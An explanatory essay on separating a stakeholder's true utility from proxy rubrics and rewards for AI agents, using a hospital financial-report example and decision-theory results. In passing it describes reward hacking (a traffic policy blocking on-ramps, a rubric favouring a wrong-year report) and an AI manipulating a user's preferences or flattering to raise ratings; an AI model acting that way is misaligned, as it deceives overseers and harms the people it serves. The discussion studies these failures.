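# Latent stakeholder preferences and unobserved true utility: specifying what an AI agent should optimise

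## True utility, proxy utility and sample-level rewards

An AI agent that works for someone needs an objective that developers have written down or trained, and that a computer can use to score the agent's output. The stakeholder, the person or group whose preferences the work should satisfy, has views about the result but no formula for them. Researchers who formalise this problem therefore distinguish three things. The true utility, written U*, scores outcomes as the stakeholder would. The proxy utility, written û, is the function used in its place. The sample-level reward, r, is the number that a single output receives during training or selection. These are easy to confuse, partly because papers often use the same letter for two of them.

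### Utilities, policies and rewards

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the option a person prefers gets the higher number. The person doesn't have to feel utility as a quantity, because the numbers only need to represent comparisons between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that the person can compare any two options, ties allowed. Transitive means that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Preferences that meet both conditions rank the options from worst to best, and any numbering that preserves this order, with equal numbers for ties, is a utility function.

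The rest of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule it uses to select actions. Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines a policy as a function that gives every possible action a probability in each state. Learning means adjusting those probabilities to increase the total reward over time. For a language model, the state can be the task x and the action a complete output y, so the policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces y given x. A scorer then returns the reward r, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

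In this set-up, the reward is the only way to tell the agent its goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, warns that rewards must therefore indicate what the designer wants accomplished, not how to accomplish it. If designers reward a chess program for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture pieces but lose the game. This is easy to fix in chess by giving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, since anyone who knows the rules can tell which has happened. Most of the work that people would like to give an agent has no final outcome that is so easy to judge.

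### Four reports

Suppose the finance director of a hospital group asks an agent for the annual financial report. The agent could submit any of four candidate reports, A, B, C and D, whose true utilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. Nobody in the example knows these numbers, including the director. But the director would prefer A to D after an afternoon studying the ledgers, and the numbers summarise facts of this kind.

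Report A has the right figures and sensible advice but looks plain. Report D looks handsome, but all its figures come from the previous year's ledger. Reports B and C use the right year, but their analysis is weaker than A's.

### Who holds which function

*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) describes the problem using three roles. The stakeholder has a preference ordering over outputs, which a utility function U*(y|x) represents. This function is latent, meaning that no one observes it directly. It gives the stakeholder's satisfaction with output y on task x, where x includes some description of what the stakeholder wants. The manager, itself an AI agent, can question the stakeholder and coordinates the work of the agents that produce y, called workers.

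The agents cannot all observe U*, so the problem has two levels. The manager decides what guidance to give, and the workers then produce outputs that do well on û(y|x), the proxy utility implied by that guidance. The guidance is good if the resulting outputs have high U*, which the manager cannot see. If every agent could observe U*, the whole team would share one objective and would only have to find good outputs. Masters and colleagues give several reasons why U* cannot be observed: the stakeholder may have specified it incompletely, feedback reveals it only sparsely, and preferences drift. They also assume that the manager usually cannot retrain the workers, which are often closed commercial models, so it has to give them explicit instructions that convey what it has learned about the director.

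*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier version of the set-up, with a client's quarterly report as its example. It includes the stakeholder's weights on cost, speed and quality in the state of the environment. The manager may see these weights only in part, and they can change during the work. Workers can have their own rewards, such as for finishing an assigned task on time, so a worker can do well by its own measure while the project goes badly.

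Positing U* assumes that the stakeholder's preferences are consistent enough to be represented by a single utility function. The ARCANE problem statement states that such a function exists only if those preferences are complete and transitive. If they are not, there is no single true utility against which to judge a proxy.

The proxy û, by contrast, is an artefact that developers can store in a file, read, edit and run on any report. Masters and colleagues include a sample proxy for almost exactly this job, a healthcare financial report. It is a rubric, a weighted list of checkable criteria whose weights add up to 100 points. Suppose report A is a PDF when the rubric calls for a DOCX file, its tone is blunt and no attention has gone into its layout, but the director minds none of this. Suppose also that report D's only fault is the wrong year, and that the largest categories of revenue and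 expense are the same in both years. The points are then as follows.

| Criterion in the sample rubric | Points available | Report A | Report D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid DOCX file | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Required sections present | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Includes a chart or table | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Revenue totals match the source | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Figures internally consistent | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Top three revenue and expense categories correct | 15 | 15 | 15 |
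| Professional tone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Actionable recommendations | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Polished formatting | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 80 |

So û(A) is 0.75 and û(D) is 0.80, and the proxy ranks the worst report above the best. Every criterion is reasonable, and one of them catches the error in D, but the weights are wrong. Wrong totals lose no more points than the wrong file format and a blunt tone combined, yet they make the document nearly worthless to this director. A careful author could fix this by changing the weights, but only if they thought of this case.

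The reward r is one number for one output, whereas true utility and û are both functions. When a worker hands in D during a training run, a checker applies the rubric to that file and returns 0.80. The learning algorithm receives only that number, not the table behind it. The reward can also differ from û. In the sample rubric, a language model judges tone, and its judgments can vary between runs. The same file might earn 10 points for tone the first time and 6 the second, which gives rewards of 0.80 and 0.76. Developers also alter r on purpose. When Masters and colleagues train their manager, they subtract one penalty for the questions it asks the stakeholder and another for the computing that the checks require. Both are worth limiting, but neither is part of the report's quality.

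The same training procedure writes the reward, before those penalties, as U*(y|x), which can mislead readers into thinking that true utility is directly observable. In the experiments, the values of U* come from "gold rubrics" written by human experts. This is legitimate, since a learned proxy needs something to be compared against. But the gold rubrics are also constructed, and the experiments assume by definition that they capture what a real stakeholder wants.

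Other papers use different terms and notation for the true objective and its proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r* for the unobserved objective and r̃ for a proxy that developers build from human annotations, AI labels or programmatic checks. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls a reward that perfectly quantifies a user's preferences a "gold reward". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, refer to a true objective and count both the scoring function and the choice of data as part of the proxy. They include the data because a cow detector whose training data shows cows only in grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand, even if its scoring function was right.

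Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a case where true utility and its proxy coincide. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, then passing the check is exactly what a stakeholder who only wants a valid proof is after. Someone who hoped to understand why the theorem is true has a different U*. Driving is a more typical case. The true objective is to drive safely and comfortably, but nobody knows how to write that as a formula, so developers train a model to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, a human might drift a little left or right, and a model gains a little score each time it predicts that drift well. These small gains add up, while rare hazards barely affect the average. One model can therefore score higher than another on imitation and still be far more dangerous.

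### Where the problem comes from

Managers knew this problem before programmers did. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects cases from medicine, war, sport and business. An insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid policyholders complained but overpaid ones did not, so new clerks soon learned the informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" The same company hoped for performance but got attendance, because it gave outstanding workers a raise of 5 per cent and nearly everyone else 4 per cent, and cancelled the entire raise for anyone with three absences or late arrivals in six months.

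Kerr traces such systems to four causes. Managers like simple, countable standards, and they overweight the parts of a job that are easy to see. Sometimes concern for fairness or morality rules out the efficient scheme. The fourth is hypocrisy, since the person handing out the rewards may be getting exactly what they want, whatever they say in public. This makes it harder to infer U* from a stakeholder's statements. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, counter that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. If they are right, a mismatch between rewards and stated hopes does not by itself prove that anyone has made a mistake, because the true utility may contain both goals.

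In what economists call a principal-agent problem, a principal delegates a task to an agent whose knowledge or effort the principal cannot fully observe. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give a small example. A mine yields gold worth either $2,000 or $500. The chance of the rich find is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if the miner shirks. The owner cannot see how hard the miner works. Under a fixed wage the miner has no reason to make an effort, so the owner pays nothing and expects $1,000. With a bonus of $100 for a rich find, the miner can expect about $67 from working hard and about $33 from shirking, which is enough of a difference to make the effort worthwhile. The owner's expected profit then rises to about $1,433. The agency loss is the gap between what the principal wants and what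 the agent delivers, and the bonus recovers most of it.

The bonus works because the owner can count the gold and knows what it is worth, even though the effort is hidden. The finance director is worse off because nobody can measure a report's value directly, and a report built on last year's ledger looks like any other until someone checks it against the source.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts, drawing on law and economics. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, as designers would like a reward function to do. Real contracts are always incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some things that matter. For example, a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks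 complete but does not cover the case where a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons: designers fail to think of a circumstance, judge it too expensive to cover, or want something that no known method can teach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so the useful question is how to design well with an incomplete reward function.

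Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. A person paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract never mentions vases, but a robot whose reward counts only boxes will go straight through it. Adding "avoid breakage" to the reward is not a general solution, since the boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients need at once. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need agents that can consult norms outside the reward they were given. A present-day language model has presumably learned from its training data to avoid the vase, but that data doesn't show whether a particular director wants a pending lawsuit mentioned on page one of a report.

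The analogy has a limit, as its authors point out. A human agent has their own utility function, which the contract has to overcome. An AI system's goal comes from its designers, so in principle there is no initial conflict. Conflict arises when the reward the designers state differs from the one they mean.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) builds on this difference and separates two sources of failure. The first is a misstated objective, as when a police force wants less crime and trains a model on arrest records, which track where officers patrol better than where crimes occur. The second is that the principal may lack information about the system's abilities before delegating (adverse selection), about what it does afterwards (moral hazard), or about whether its output meets the objective at all (non-verifiability).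 LaCroix holds that either source is enough on its own to cause failure. The rubric that ranks D above A is a misstated objective. If the rubric instead gave the totals enough weight to rank A first, but the checker had no access to the current ledger, the checker would pass D's figures and D would get full marks. The fault would then lie in r, because û would be correct.

The distinction is useful but not exact. Objectives are often misstated because information is missing, and LaCroix grants that the two problems feed each other in practice. It is also somewhat imprecise to say that a system with a perfect objective is not aligned because no one can monitor it. An agent that nobody can check might still submit report A every time. The principal would then lack grounds for relying on it, which is a serious problem but a different one from receiving report D.

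LaCroix also raises the question of whose interests count. The director asked for the report, but the hospital group's lenders and nurses also have a stake in its contents and might rank the four candidates differently. Improving the weights and checkers does not settle whose ranking U* is supposed to represent.

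## Stating whose preferences count, over what, and on what scale

Writing the true utility of the hospital group's report as U*(y|x) assumes that utility is a function of the finished document, so two runs that end in the same file are equally good. The notation doesn't specify whose satisfaction counts, at what date, or what a difference of 0.3 means. Papers often settle these questions in a line or two, though much of the later mathematics depends on the answers.

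### Outputs, outcomes, trajectories and policies

Single outputs are the easiest thing to judge, because a judge needs only the file. They suit a report well enough, since the director mostly cares about the document. But if the agent read patient records that it should not have opened while producing report A, the file would be the same, and so would a utility over outputs. A utility over final outcomes covers more, such as whether the lenders renew a loan after reading the report, but leaves out snooping that had no consequences. To count the snooping, U* has to be a function of the trajectory, the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. Some preferences are over policies, because they depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. For example, the director may object to an agent that would have invented the figures if the ledger had been missing, even though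 the ledger was there.

A wider domain makes U* harder to learn from behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that favours apples explains the purchases, but so does one that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other. Anyone who wants to score whole trajectories therefore has to restrict the function's form first.

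### When rewards can express the preference

Reinforcement learning usually uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each form includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

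A smaller case makes the obstacle visible. Suppose the director will accept amounts in thousands of dollars or in millions, but not a mixture. The agent fills in the revenue table and then the expense table. Write f for the reward on the first table and g for the reward on the second, each depending only on the unit in that table. If both consistent reports are to earn the highest possible total, M, then

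f(thousands) + g(thousands) = M and f(millions) + g(millions) = M.

The totals for the two mixed reports, f(thousands) + g(millions) and f(millions) + g(thousands), must then add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M, and the mixed reports score as high as the consistent ones. One remedy is to record the first unit in the agent's state, so that g can depend on it. Another is to score the report once, when it is complete.

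Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that, for any finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to write a correct reward.

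*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts with preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. If these preferences obey the four axioms of expected utility theory, explained below, there is a utility function u over histories. The designer can then set the agent's reward at each step to the amount by which that step raised u. In general this reward depends on the entire history. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also obey a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same first step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by some factor from 0 to 1, which can shrink a preference but never reverse it. The director's preference about units breaks this rule, because thousands is the better choice for the second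 table if the first table uses thousands, and the worse choice if the first uses millions.

Bowling and colleagues' framework treats the director's worry about invented figures differently, because it assumes that nobody prefers one policy to another when both produce identical histories. If the ledger never goes missing, an honest agent and one that would invent missing figures do produce identical histories. The director can accept this assumption if the worry is that the ledger might go missing one day, since the environment can include that possibility, but not if the director objects to the agent's disposition for its own sake.

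Other formal languages have different limits. Reward machines give rewards that depend on a limited memory of past events, and linear temporal logic states conditions on how events unfold, such as "eventually" or "always". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that both can produce an ordering of policies that Markov rewards cannot. Markov rewards can also produce orderings that linear temporal logic cannot. When the policies and the environment are deterministic, a temporal-logic formula is either true or false of each policy, so it cannot put three policies in a strict order.

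### What the numbers mean

For the director's four reports, any numbers in the right order will serve as a utility function. Gerard Debreu's representation theorem of 1954 extends this to infinite sets of options, provided that preferences are continuous as well as complete and transitive. Continuity means, roughly, that if one option beats another, options very close to the first also beat options very close to the second. This fails for a director who would give up any amount of polish for the slightest gain in accuracy, when both vary continuously. That director ranks every pair of reports consistently, yet no utility function represents the ranking. Where a utility function exists, only the order of its values carries information, so any strictly increasing transformation of it represents the same preferences.

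An agent needs only a ranking to choose among finished reports, but a ranking is not enough to choose among instructions, whose results vary from run to run. Suppose one set of instructions always leads to report B, with a utility of 0.6. Another leads to A (0.9) or D (0.1) with equal chance, an average of 0.5, so the first set looks better. Squaring every utility keeps the four reports in the same order, but B is then worth 0.36 and the second set averages (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so the second set looks better. If U* is only a ranking, neither calculation is more correct than the other.

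John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what else it takes. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which give each outcome a known probability, and it has four axioms. Preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive, just like preferences over reports, and they must also satisfy two further conditions:

- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
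- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences obey all four axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. That function is unique up to a positive affine change, replacing u with au + b, where a is positive. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is such a change, but squaring is not.

Continuity also suggests how to measure the scale. We can ask the director what chance p of getting A, with D otherwise, would be just as good as B for certain. On the original scale, 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.6, so p is 0.625. On the squared scale, 0.81p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.36, so p is about 0.44. A director who answers 0.44 is more willing to gamble, and the squared scale is the correct one for that director.

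Masters and colleagues call U* ordinal and cite Debreu, but the manager in their set-up maximises the average of U* over random outputs, and a ranking alone does not define an average. In practice, the gold rubrics provide the scale. An expert who gives one criterion 20 points and another 10 is therefore also deciding, in effect, how much risk the manager should take. The published principles for writing these rubrics cover topics such as specificity and partial credit, but not risk.

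Independence met with scepticism from the start, and Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints can violate it. Suppose the director wants the best quality at an average cost of no more than $100 a report. The director then prefers a $100 report of quality 0.6 to a $150 report of quality 0.9, because the second breaks the limit. If each is mixed half and half with a $50 report, the average costs fall to $75 and $100. Both mixtures are now within the limit, so the director prefers the one containing the $150 report. No single utility function can reproduce this reversal. The limit would fit the axioms if it were shorthand for a price on overspending, but finance directors often do have fixed budgets.

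### One stakeholder or several

The lenders and nurses may rank the reports differently from the director. The usual argument for adding up their utilities is John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the group's preferences obey them too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

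U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + b

The indifference assumption makes the group's utility depend only on the members' utilities. For the group and for each member, the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the group must also share any member's strict preference when the other members are indifferent, the weights can all be positive.

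The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. Suppose a nurses' representative scores A, B, C and D at 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, because only C analyses staffing. With equal weights, C comes first with a total of 1.4, against 1.2 for A. But the director's utility is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so tripling it represents the same preferences. A then comes first with 3.0, against 2.4 for C. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone has compared the director's units with the nurses', and no set of choices between gambles provides that comparison.

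In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to applying the independence axiom to group preferences. Suppose a hospital has one bonus and two equally deserving nurses. The equally weighted sum of their expected utilities is the same whether the hospital tosses a coin or gives the bonus to the first nurse, but many people find the coin toss fairer. Someone who agrees can try to count fairness as part of the outcomes, but then a nurse's utility depends on how the hospital made its decision as well as on who got the money.

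Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, take the average utility of a population as the target for language models and cite Harsanyi in support. In a version of their example, 70 per cent of users mildly favour an option, at +1, and 30 per cent strongly oppose it, at −10. The average is −2.3, which is worse than the alternative that everyone rates at 0. The option would still win a majority vote, and the standard method of fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons also ranks it higher. The −10 and the +1 are on the same scale because the model assumes that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random noise, so a user who chooses more consistently counts as caring more. This convention is workable, but people can also be consistent because they are decisive or because they find the question easy.

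### Preferences that change

A director's priorities can change between requesting work and receiving it. In their model of mixed teams of people and agents, Masters and colleagues suggest representing this by treating the stakeholder either as another agent who updates the preference weights or as a part of the environment in which the weights change over time. Either way, the model records the change but does not determine whether the old or the new weights should be used to judge the work.

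The choice becomes harder when the agent can cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates each showing at −100, but would rate it at +100 after becoming a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each showing. The first showing scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so the best policy on any plan longer than two steps is to convert him.

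Judging everything by Bob's initial values avoids this if he starts out sensible. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, the best policy by those values is to keep him one, and to bring him back if he drifts away. Optimising for initial values can also harm the person who holds them. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. An assistant that optimises his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates each step at −10.

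Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the agent for changing the person |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early values; may make the later person miserable |
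| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on improving on that course; bad influence can remain |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Makes the agent less capable; clickbait can still pay |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that version |
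| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD. A policy qualifies only if every reachable version of the person, judging by that version's values, rates it at least as high as the agent doing nothing. The agent then picks a qualifying policy that no other policy can improve on for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. Carroll and colleagues add that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. If the system were teaching Bob to enjoy exercise, the −100 might seem acceptable, so the numbers alone do not distinguish education from manipulation.

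The same incentive arises for the financial report if the director's verdict after delivery determines the agent's score. The agent could earn full marks for D by persuading the director that last year's figures are good enough. Carroll and colleagues liken the standard way of training language models on human feedback to the final-reward objective, and suggest that flattery and deception by such models may be examples of this kind of influence.

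### Whether a true utility exists

The choices so far assume that the stakeholder has complete and transitive preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often do not. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure country without political freedom may prefer neither without being indifferent. An indifferent person would take whichever country came with an extra $100, whereas this person would still prefer neither. No utility function can represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

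*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) notes that behavioural data rarely distinguish incommensurability, the lack of a common measure for two values, from equality or uncertainty. An agent that maximises a utility function fitted to such data may steadily steer people towards one option in a choice they have not made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give career paths as an example.

One argument for completeness is that gaps in a person's preferences are irrational because they leave the person open to exploitation. Suppose the director prefers A to A′, a copy of A with a misprint, but cannot rank C against either. The director has no preference against swapping A for C, or then C for A′, so makes both trades and ends up with something worse than A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Thornley and Petersen, reply that a person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they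 have already turned down. This seems right, and it requires only that the person remember past offers.

Cyclic preferences are a more serious problem than incomplete ones. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of utilities can represent those preferences, and none of the three options is best. Masters and colleagues assume transitivity, but they also cite critiques reporting that realistic preferences systematically violate it. Majority voting can produce a cycle even when every voter's preferences are transitive. If the director ranks the reports A, B, C, the lenders rank them B, C, A, and the nurses rank them C, A, B, then two of the three parties prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities cannot produce a cycle, but unlike voting, it requires comparing utilities between people.

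Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object to optimising for preferences even if the preferences were complete. They think that preferences result from people's values and reasons, and that a system which knows only the preferences will generalise badly. Knowing that the director prefers A to D is little help in judging a fifth report, but knowing that the director wants lenders to have accurate figures helps much more. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, which the people concerned would negotiate and agree. A good accountant would refuse to present last year's figures as this year's, even if the director preferred the old ones. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that role standards can be incommensurable too. An accountant's duties of candour and confidentiality may have no common measure. Role standards therefore do not remove hard choices,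 though they can still rule out things that a stakeholder wants.

A more modest defence treats U* as a modelling device. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a true utility function to study when maximising a proxy does harm, and shows that different conclusions require different amounts of structure in that function. We can conclude that the state that maximises the proxy is not the best one if we assume only that some states are best. We can conclude that it is worse than the starting point if we also have an ordering of states, which may be incomplete. Other results require a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation, but none requires a single correct set of numbers. Someone who doubts that the director has a utility function can therefore still hold that D is a worse report than A.

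This defence has limits. When the features of a state include the well-being of different people, Neth's model assumes that the problem of comparing their well-being is already solved. Neth also points out that an AI system could satisfy all the axioms and still kill everyone. Finally, a ranking alone is enough to reject report D, but not to decide whether the director should take B for certain or gamble on A.

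## Defining the gap between proxy and true utility

Given a true utility, even a hypothetical one, we can measure how far a proxy is from it. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same two proxies differently. Here are two proxies for the director's four reports.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean squared error | Correlation with U* | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility U* | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | | | |
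| Proxy P1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Proxy P2 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.90 | 0.3 |

P2's scores are much closer to the true ones than P1's. But P2 ranks B first, so an agent that submits the report with the highest proxy score gives the director a true utility of 0.6 when 0.9 was available. P1 scores three of the reports far too low but still ranks A first.

### Squared error

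Masters and colleagues define the "utility gap" as the expected squared difference between the two functions:

L = E[(U*(y|x) − û(y|x))²]

For P1 the differences are 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the mean of their squares is 0.43/4 = 0.1075. For P2 the differences are 0.2, −0.15, 0 and 0, and the mean is 0.0156, so P2 is the better proxy by this measure. Masters and colleagues call reducing this gap the fundamental goal of alignment research, which is a strong claim given that result.

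Squared error doesn't measure whether a mistake changes the order of two reports, and it counts a difference in units as a mistake. Replacing P1 with 2.5 × P1 − 0.1 changes the scores to 0.9, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.15 and lowers the error to 0.004, well below P2's. Yet an agent using the new scores would make the same choices as before, both between reports and between gambles on them. P2's error stays above 0.015 under any such rescaling.

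Other papers use the plain difference. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" for each output as the true reward minus the proxy reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, averages the absolute difference over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Singha also says that reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward is far above the true reward for some state and action, which seems too broad. Adding 10 to every proxy score would meet this definition everywhere without changing which report the agent submits.

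Squared error is the right measure when someone uses the scores as quantities. Suppose the director orders a new draft whenever a report scores below 0.5. The director then makes the correct decision on all four reports when using P2, but sends back all four, including A, when using P1.

### Order equivalence and regret

Two utilities are order equivalent on a set of outputs if, for every pair in the set,

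û(y₁|x) > û(y₂|x) if and only if U*(y₁|x) > U*(y₂|x).

P1 passes this test, but P2 fails because it reverses one of the six pairs. Kendall's tau turns the test into a score by subtracting the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order, then dividing by the total. P1 scores 1 and P2 scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses tau to grade learned reward functions for pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway driving. Tau ignores the size of the loss from each mistake, so swapping A with B counts the same as swapping B with C, although the first can lose 0.3 and the second only 0.1.

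Masters and colleagues grade their rubrics with a different ranking score, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). They list eight outputs in the proxy's order, add up the true utilities with weights that shrink down the list (1, 0.63, 0.5 and so on), and divide by the total for the correct order. Rubrics from their final manager averaged 0.87, against 0.80 for rubrics that the untrained model wrote without consulting the stakeholder. These averages are hard to interpret without a baseline. On the director's four reports, P2 scores 0.93, but a random order averages 0.86 and the exact reverse of the correct order still gets 0.70. The baselines will differ for other sets of outputs, but a proxy can score near 0.9 and still rank the wrong output first. NDCG is also not purely ordinal, since adding a positive constant to every true utility moves the score towards 1.

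Regret is the true utility lost by taking the proxy's favourite:

regret = max U*(y|x) − U*(ŷ|x), where ŷ is the output with the highest û.

Regret is the most direct measure for an agent that picks one output from a known set, but it ignores how the proxy ranks the options below the top one. A proxy that gives A 0.9 and the other three reports 0.1 each has zero regret, even though it cannot distinguish B from D. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out that if a user prefers A to B to C and the agent has learned the order A, C, B, the agent will behave perfectly until A becomes unavailable, and then it will pick the worst option left.

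Researchers usually measure regret in reinforcement learning by training a policy on the learned reward and seeing how well it performs. Gleave and colleagues note that this can make a correct reward look wrong, because the training itself can fail.

### Two criteria that conflict

Masters and colleagues measure misalignment by the utility gap, a squared error, but they call a system "functionally aligned" if û and U* are order equivalent on everything that the manager and workers might produce. Moving from P1 to P2 cuts the gap by 85 per cent, but the system is no longer functionally aligned. A gap of zero would satisfy both criteria, but an imperfect proxy can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

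They add that optimising an order-equivalent proxy yields the same optimal policy as optimising the true utility. This holds for an agent that can reliably produce whichever output scores highest. It also holds for best-of-K sampling, one of their proposed uses, in which the workers draft K reports and the manager keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Order is not enough for another proposed use, which resamples the candidates in proportion to their scores. If the four reports are the candidates, resampling by P1 keeps report D 10 per cent of the time, about twice as often as resampling by U* would. Order is also not enough for choices under risk, such as the earlier one between B for certain and a gamble on A or D.

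A third case is training that penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before training. The objective is then

E[û(y|x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π favours outputs that were unlikely under π_ref. The best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(û(y|x)/β). Suppose the reference policy produces the four reports equally often and β is 0.1. Optimising U* yields A 94 per cent of the time, with an average true utility of 0.88. Optimising P1 yields A only 64 per cent of the time, with an average of 0.77. P1 ranks the reports perfectly, but its scores lie closer together, so the same penalty holds the policy back more.

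Masters and colleagues train their manager with such a penalty. They also standardise the rewards for each task by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes the effect of any change of units but preserves the relative spacing of the scores, which is not defined for an ordinal utility.

### Correlation under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts with how designers choose a proxy. They imagine typical behaviour and look for something that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In one example, a few autonomous cars drive among many human ones in a traffic simulator. The true objective is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive as usual, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed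 freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if its Pearson correlation with the true reward, over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, is some r greater than 0:

r = E[ (û − mean of û)/σ_û · (U* − mean of U*)/σ_U ]

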